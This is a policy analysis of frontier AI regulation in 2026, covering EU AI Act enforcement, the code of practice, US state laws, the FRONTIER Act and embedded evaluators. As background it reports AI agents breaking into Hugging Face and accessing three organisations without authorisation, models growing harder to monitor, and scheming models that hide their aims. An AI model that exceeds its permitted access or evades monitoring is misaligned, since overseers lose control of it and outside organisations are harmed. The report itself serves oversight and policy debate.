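After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, some EU lawmakers and the European Commission disagreed about whether the Act covered the incident. The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, said current rules do not apply to the research, testing or development phase. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer's loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

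The Commission has some basis for its view. As KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) explains, Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development, which would mean little if the duty began only at release. A company that was already selling the model in Europe when its test went wrong would find it hard to invoke the exclusion for research before release. The lawmakers' view seems stronger for a model that no one has sold. A developer could run such a model in its laboratory for years, and it isn't clear that the Act would let the Commission examine it.

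A developer can also keep a model out of Europe. The Commission treats a free download as placing a model on the market unless the developer clearly rules out distribution and use in the Union. In 2024, Meta withheld the licence for some of its Llama models from people and companies based there. If another firm builds an excluded model into a product for European customers, that firm takes on the provider's duties, though it may know little about how the model was trained.

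### A voluntary code for a compulsory law

The Act describes the duties in general terms. A code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in the details in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the code.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The list overstates how many frontier developers have promised outside testing, because several signatories probably train nothing near the threshold. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that have no systemic-risk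 model and don't plan to develop one can choose whether to sign the safety chapter.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said it created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. No major Chinese developer is on the Commission's list of signatories either. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the companies that have not signed.

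The Act still binds all of them if they place models on the European market. A developer that does not sign the code must tell the Commission how it intends to comply, and the Commission's guidelines suggest that it compare its measures with the code's and explain the gaps. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, adds that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and more demands for access to their models. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories also expected smaller fines and that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

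The Commission has a reasonable case for questioning non-signatories more closely, because it knows what signatories have promised to do but has to find out what Meta or DeepSeek is doing instead. Port inspectors have a similar reason to inspect ships from non-member countries more closely. Still, a company that faces more questions and higher fines for declining to sign could fairly say that the code is less voluntary than it looks.

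Signing the code has not so far protected companies from scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers closest to a formal investigation, both signed the whole code. The Commission has not named the recipients of its first requests, so it is impossible to tell whether non-signatories have had to answer more of them.

### When outsiders test a model

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their systemic-risk models but doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. The commitment to outside evaluation comes from the code's safety chapter, and it may be one of the measures Meta considered excessive. Meta could argue that good internal tests satisfy the Act, and the Commission would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

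Under the code, a signatory must have both its own staff and independent evaluators test a model before release. They do this for each systemic risk the developer has identified, which must always include four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- help with large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

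Evaluators must know the relevant field, have experience of testing models, and be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. The developer gives them the access, time and computing power the tests require. Depending on the risk, this may include access to the model's internal workings and to a version with few or no safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. This is a more serious examination than the six-day review at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, but it covers only one model at a time and gives evaluators no authority to search the company for other models.

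The developer sends the AI Office a report on the model, attaching the evaluators' reports as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The report is usually due by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. No regulator has to approve the release. The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable and explains how the evaluators' findings affected its decision.

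A developer can do without outside evaluators in either of two situations:

1. The new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. It must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.
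2. The developer looked for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

A reference model must either have gone through the code's full assessment or have been on the market before the code was published. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the model. Under the code, developers count as having this knowledge of their own models, but for another developer's model they need its parameters and all the information a full assessment would require.

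This favours established companies. Suppose Alder, the large developer in the earlier example, has outsiders test its flagship model and then releases a cheaper one with lower scores. Alder can skip outside testing of the cheaper model by citing the flagship as a reference. Birch, the small developer, releases its first model, which is no more capable than Alder's cheaper one. Birch can't use Alder's flagship as a reference because it has no access to that model's internal details, so it has to find evaluators. The AI Office may help, but Birch still has to arrange testing that Alder can skip for an equally capable model.

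The code's requirement applies in the same words to every signatory with a systemic-risk model, but its design is better at providing equal assurance than at imposing equal burdens. The amount of testing depends on the risk rather than a fixed number of days, and the exception for similar models drops tests that would probably reveal little. A model at the very frontier that can do something new should never qualify for that exception, whoever developed it.

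The exception for a failed search is harder to defend on these grounds. If Alder finds evaluators and Birch doesn't, both can release their models, but the public has independent evidence about only one. A shortage of qualified evaluators is a real problem, and it would be harsh to block a small company's release because of it. The Commission could instead test the model itself when nobody else can.

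The code also requires developers to let an adequate number of independent evaluators test a model after release, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Evaluators must get free access to the most capable version on sale and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can't normally delay the publication of findings by more than 30 business days, and they must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing confidential user data. This lets evaluators criticise a model without depending on the developer's goodwill, though the developer still sets the criteria for selecting evaluators.

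### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. It can also have a model withdrawn or recalled, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher figure is the limit, so the maximum fine can be a larger share of a small company's turnover. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could pay at most €600 million, or 3 percent. One with €50 million could in theory pay €15 million, or 30 percent, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

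The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026 to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, including some in China. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the Union, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but this seems too late because Borak (2026) had reported them by the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

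The documents were titled "Simple request for information", and for some other AI products a simple request creates no duty to reply. But for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq, Article 91 lets the Commission require any information it needs to judge compliance. The request must warn that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to a fine. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92.

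One set of questions, on safety, security, monitoring after release, and independent external evaluations, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Contacting dozens of companies on three continents within a month is quick for a new regulator, but any written answers are the developers' own accounts.

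In October the Commission's AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents from that summer. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the office did so after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. One incident was the Hugging Face breach, and in the other Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes later questions about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the Union, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

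Both companies had replied by 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the Act's research exemptions. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. It has not fined either company. A formal case would be the first real test of whether the Act applies to a model in its developer's laboratory.

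The Commission has limited ability to check what companies tell it. The New Indian Express reports that the AI Office has around 125 staff. The chairs of the code's safety chapter wanted 200 people to implement the Act, half of them in the AI safety unit. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the Union to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. The Commission has begun building secure environments where it can test models itself.

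The Commission may also struggle to get access to the models. The American radio station KFGO reported that by May 2026 OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. The New Indian Express later reported that testing Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, took the Union months because of American export control orders. An official admitted that this could happen again. Even a developer that wants to keep its European customers may be unable to cooperate if its own government forbids it.

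### The argument over burden

Developers object to the law's demands as well as to being singled out. Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty has some merit, because the code repeatedly asks for "adequate" or "appropriate" measures, and a company may not learn what these terms mean until the Commission disagrees with it. More exact rules would be easier to follow but would probably go out of date within a year or two. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want the industry to lead in setting safety standards. This could produce rules that engineers find workable, but the companies would be helping to write the standards the Commission uses to judge them.

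The Commission replies that signing the code reduces paperwork and gives companies more certainty than proving compliance in their own way. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, also said that AI stakeholders had helped design the code and that it was "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. This is a fair answer to a company choosing between the code and another way of complying, but it doesn't address Kaplan's claim that the code goes beyond the Act. That claim seems at least partly right about outside testing.

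President Donald Trump has accused the European Union of using its technology laws to target American firms, and the first two formal cases under the AI Act may both be against American developers. The Act's wording does not single them out, and the Commission's first requests also went to European and Asian companies. American firms develop most of the models above the threshold that Europeans use, so even an impartial regulator would investigate them most often. The accusation would be stronger if a European or Chinese developer had a similar incident and the Commission took no action.

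## American laws that set duties by a developer's size

American legislators have usually based developers' duties on both computing power and finances. California, New York and Illinois all reserve their main duties for "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but the leading bill there also sorts developers by revenue and spending. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, places its heaviest duties on any developer whose model exceeds a computing power threshold, however little the developer earns.

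### What the states require

Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, explain that California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP. That threshold is ten times the European one and, by the formula in the previous section, about thirty times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Every covered developer must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

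SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and work with third parties. They must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check whether it is following the framework.

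New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, once a year from 2028.

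| Law or bill | Who owes the main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers with a 10^26 FLOP model and over $500 million in yearly revenue | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, much as in California | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
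| New York, S. 10373 (pending) | Large frontier developers under the RAISE Act | Annual report by an outside verifier, who must have state accreditation from 2029 |

A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue, so even a company just over the $500 million threshold might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to delay a model.

The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would add the outside check that the RAISE Act lacks, and an Assembly bill, A11636, addresses the same subject. Under the Senate bill, a verifier would report each year on whether the developer followed its framework and where the framework is too vague to test. The verifier would also check whether the developer had good reason for its redactions and whether its statements to the public and officials matched the findings. Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier they had no financial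 ties to. After that, they could use only verifiers accredited by the state. The state could also bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs at a frontier developer for some time afterwards. The verifier itself would publish the summary, so the developer would have less chance to soften it.

If an auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, a company that promised little will pass more easily. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. A company may have an innocent reason for this, since lawyers will be careful about any promise that carries a fine. Still, two companies could both pass such an audit even though one had promised much stronger safeguards, so a pass would not give outsiders the same assurance about both.

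California has also considered two bills that focus on those who check AI developers. SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to verify developers, and an early version offered verified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state, which would take complaints about their conduct. Neither bill set duties mainly by a developer's size, but both bear on equality because an audit duty achieves much less if one company hires a competent auditor and its rival hires a friend who may go easy on it.

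### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The main federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it. The bill uses the same computing threshold as California, more than 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. It also sets two tests of a developer's size, which count the developer's affiliates.

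| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | A public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | A published framework; registration; regular reports on internal use | Annual audit of whether the company follows its framework |
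| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | A written response to each assessment | Continuing assessment of whether the safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. Violating the reporting, audit or assessment duties can cost a developer up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year.

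The two outside checks serve different purposes. The annual audit shows whether the company did what it said it would do. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, but does not need a government licence. The auditor may see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, though the company can require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying. Federal officials would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which should limit how much a company gains by promising little.

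A very large developer must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed to judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is awkward to apply because the organisation would have to estimate a model's benefits as well as its harms. A developer with a very useful product could argue that it should be allowed to run larger risks than a competitor.

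A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organisations. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed testing methods. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had found the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law.

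The developer would still choose and pay its verifier. The threat of losing a licence gives the verifier a reason to be strict, but a very strict verifier could lose one of the market's few customers. The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The main sanction under the bill would be the loss of a licence after something had already gone wrong, although Fathom describes verifiers as accountable for real-world outcomes.

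The verification duty doesn't begin until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organisation with room for a client. If nobody qualifies, the largest developers face only the annual audit. This seems more sensible than ordering companies to hire verifiers that don't exist, but it gives a reluctant administration an easy way to delay the duty.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier developer's model, regardless of the developer's size, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring up to ten years in prison. Fathom wants the government to have milder powers it could use earlier, which would help because a small developer might otherwise face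 no outside check until the Secretary suspended its model.

The bill also covers more of what happens inside the laboratory than SB 53 does. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model, even if no one is killed or injured. The Hugging Face breach, which did not trigger California's reporting duty, would probably have triggered this one. However, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, an exemption similar to the military ones in nuclear safeguards and the AI Act.

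### How the bill treats foreign developers

The FRONTIER Act covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a large enough model, and it has no separate clause on foreign companies. In American law, foreign commerce normally means trade between the United States and other countries, so a Chinese or French company that sells such a model to Americans would be covered. Publishing weights for Americans to download probably counts too, because the bill defines deployment as making a model available for use, modification or copying. A laboratory with no American business would most likely not be covered.

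The spending test may let some foreign developers avoid the audits. It counts only money that a company pays or owes "in interstate or foreign commerce". When a Chinese developer pays Chinese engineers and rents a Chinese data centre, that spending may not count, even if it comes to billions. A court could read the phrase more broadly, but as written, the bill could impose different duties on American and foreign companies with equal budgets.

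Enforcement would also be harder abroad. The Attorney General could seek penalties and an injunction, but a company with no American assets might ignore both. The law on Chinese company audits worked because companies risked removal from American exchanges. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable provision for keeping a model off the market if its developer refuses an audit. An emergency order could bind others who knowingly help the developer violate it, perhaps including an American firm that hosts the model, but such an order requires an imminent catastrophe.

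### The fight over state law

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bill would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The override covers more developers than the duties do. It defines an AI developer as anyone who builds or owns an AI model, with no minimum for computing power or revenue. A company too small for a federal audit could therefore be exempt from state audits too. Congress may have good reasons to spare small companies, but this clause would also prevent a state from auditing one that it thought had become dangerous.

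A separate proposal would override much more state law. On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its first title would impose a three-year ban, which Congress could renew, on state regulation of how developers build models. States could still regulate how people use AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to have licensed auditors review them every six months. Those audit rules would also expire after three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

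In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a tax bill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called the ban "too blunt" because it offered no federal rules in place of the state ones, CNA reported in *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

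Industry groups want a single national standard. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers seems right that some rules conflict, but his example was age verification. The state laws on frontier AI exempt small businesses from their main duties and are fairly similar to one another, so his complaint is weaker there. It would be stronger if several states created their own licences for auditors.

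### After the midterm elections

The June draft was split into 11 bills, and over the summer the House Science Committee approved those assigned to it. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined bill might get a vote in December.

The November 2026 elections changed who will write the final version of the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats ahead by at least 259 seats to 173 in the new House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill, and she may advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement,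 in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

Trahan's outline would also let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, and would override only weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that someone would have to decide which laws count as more protective. That may be difficult if, for example, a state requires fewer audits but gives its auditors better access. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released their own outline that month.

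A bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control the committees, but Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so on these figures Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan support for rules on frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster, since Democrats also won full control of six more state governments.

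### What Anthropic and OpenAI support

Anthropic backed the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, then called for further regulation. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they fly. Qualified outsiders, either a public agency or private organisations authorised by the government, would test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed.

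Anthropic's accompanying proposal covered developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic wanted these thresholds reviewed annually and eventually replaced with ones based on capability, because it expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time. It also proposed assigning evaluators to developers so that a company couldn't pick a lenient one. This would fix the main weakness in the FRONTIER Act's market for verifiers, but it would give officials another way to favour or punish a company.

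On 30 November Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation based on five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in more detail:

1. Developers would assess risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
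2. A government agency or licensed third parties would test models and audit developers, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release.
3. Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
4. A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and regulators could extend the wait.
5. Regulators could stop the training or release of a model whose safety and security did not match its capabilities.

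The duties would apply to companies with models at or near the frontier. Amodei wants federal law to set mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they obeyed every rule. He rejects a complete halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable.

A company might want the waiting period to apply to its rivals too, because a developer that waits 90 days while a competitor doesn't could lose much of its lead. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version on its own models. Revenue-based exemptions matter too, because a small laboratory that uses AI to improve AI could reach the frontier before its revenue crossed any threshold.

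Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile piece from a conservative site, claims that Anthropic wants rules that would put its own associates in charge of checking everyone else, citing the company's financial and personal ties to the AI safety movement. The accusation that Amodei only wants to hinder competitors is hard to reconcile with duties that would also bind Anthropic. But the concern about who does the checking should be addressed whatever his motives, and the FRONTIER Act partly addresses it by requiring verifiers to report their funding and prove their independence.

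OpenAI's support is more limited. On 15 September Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including the mandatory independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls this the company's first support for a federal audit requirement. OpenAI could still oppose the rest of the bill, but its endorsement means that two of the leading developers accept that Congress should make audits compulsory.

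### Three developers and six tests

The three hypothetical companies from the start of the report, with some figures added, show who these thresholds catch.

- Alder, the large incumbent, earned $20 billion from AI last year and $45 billion over three years. It spent $40 billion on AI in those three years and trained its main model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP.
- Birch is now a rich start-up with no revenue. It has spent $4 billion on AI in three years, half of it last year, and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.
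- Cedar is a foreign company that publishes its weights and has users in the United States. It earned $300 million from AI last year and $600 million over three years, spent $2.4 billion on AI in the same three years, half of it last year, and trained its model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Duty | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: incident reports | Yes | Yes | No |
| SB 53: published framework | Yes | No | No |
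| Illinois: annual audit | Yes | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act: annual audit | Yes | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's June proposal: independent evaluator | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Birch has used twice the computing power needed to count as a frontier developer and spent four times the amount in the FRONTIER Act's test for a large one. It is still exempt from the annual audit because the bill requires both high spending and a certain amount of revenue. If Birch began selling $20 million of subscriptions a year, its total revenue would pass $50 million in the third year and it would have to be audited, though its model might be no more dangerous than before. Anthropic's proposal would already cover Birch because a company can meet its test with either revenue or spending.

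The American laws do not cover Cedar because its model is too small. If it trained a new one with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have to file the FRONTIER Act's basic reports, and its revenue would be high enough for an audit. But if Cedar had spent $1.8 billion of its $2.4 billion on staff and data centres at home, and a court decided that this money did not count, the remaining $600 million would be below the $1 billion threshold. Cedar would then need no audit, while an American company with the same accounts would.

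### Models, companies or capabilities

Computing power is a practical threshold because a developer can estimate the total before training begins, and a regulator can compare it with records of chip use. It also applies equally to start-ups and large companies. But a fixed threshold can miss an efficiently trained model such as DeepSeek-V3, and over time it covers more companies that are well behind the frontier, as the European threshold shows.

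Rules based on the company make sense for duties that concern the whole organisation, such as protecting weights or monitoring internal use. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". He has a good argument about burden, since the same audit would occupy a far larger share of Birch's staff than of Alder's. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, as Birch's model also shows.

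Spending is a better measure of size for this purpose. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a 2025 proposal to limit state AI laws, would have defined frontier developers by their yearly spending on AI research and development. A company that can spend $2 billion a year on AI can afford an auditor even if it has no customers. But a spending test would miss a developer that built something dangerous cheaply, perhaps by copying a larger model's behavior.

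Capability is the measure closest to what the law is meant to control. If two models can both help someone attack a power grid, the public has the same reason to want both checked, whatever they cost to train. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it crosses the threshold. A developer that wanted to avoid the duty could test carelessly, and a model might hide what it can do. The results would also usually arrive after training, too late to trigger a duty that should begin before training.

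A law could apply the three measures in sequence. It could require a short outside test of every model above a low computing threshold, even if the developer had no revenue. Models that showed dangerous capabilities would then get a full examination, and only developers with large budgets would need audits of the whole company. Birch and Cedar would each face a brief check that the main American bill doesn't now require, but they would avoid most of Alder's duties if the check found no dangerous capabilities.

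The FRONTIER Act would make it difficult to extend duties to smaller developers later. It requires the Under Secretary to review its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending at least every two years, taking account of more efficient training methods, but allows the Under Secretary only to raise them. If a dangerous model could one day be trained with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

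## The White House accord and evaluators placed inside AI companies

While the FRONTIER Act waited in committee in autumn 2026, some developers offered to give outside evaluators access without a law requiring it. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether its training methods produce models that behave as intended. Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

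Amodei was alarmed that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he thought every frontier company should act as if the breach had been its own. His plan for slowing AI development puts embedded evaluators before any coordination between companies or governments. A company that promises to slow down has to convince its rivals that it has done so, and an evaluator working inside the company could help.

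Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to match Anthropic's commitment. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days later, cites supportive posts by Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Agreeing terms with an evaluator is much harder than supporting the idea in a post.

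Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A bank can't choose its supervisors or turn them away, and the law entitles them to see its records, whereas an AI company lets evaluators in under a contract it can decline to renew. Bank supervisors also keep most of their findings confidential, while AI evaluators expect to publish theirs. Supervisors' findings don't always lead to repairs. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had not pushed hard enough for the bank to fix the problems.

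### What the evaluators asked for

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They want all frontier companies to embed evaluators, on at least these conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and decide what their reports say. Developers do not own them, govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
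2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them report disagreements, whether with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. They can speak directly to the board. The company can redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and has limited time to do it.
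4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on their funding even after a critical report.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar risk work, including private conversations with staff. The only exceptions protect data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

Some signatories work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Transluce, so they have an interest in wide access and secure funding. But the rules on payment and conflicts of interest would restrict these organisations too, and they might lose work as a result. The conditions are also the same for companies of every size, so they would burden a small developer much more than a large one.

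Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also argues for deep access. It thinks tests of a finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model hides aims that its developer did not intend. It therefore wants outsiders to examine how the developer trained the model, including intermediate versions, the tasks and rewards used, and the developer's response to warning signs. If one stage of training rewarded a model for concealing mistakes, the records might show this even if the final version behaved well in tests. Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it would gain from demand for them, but Seth and Sankarapu's argument about hidden objectives supports a similar conclusion.

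### Four layers of control

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The White House lists SpaceX in place of xAI, which it owns. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text, in which each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

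1. Internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
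4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and to see that the company acts on them.

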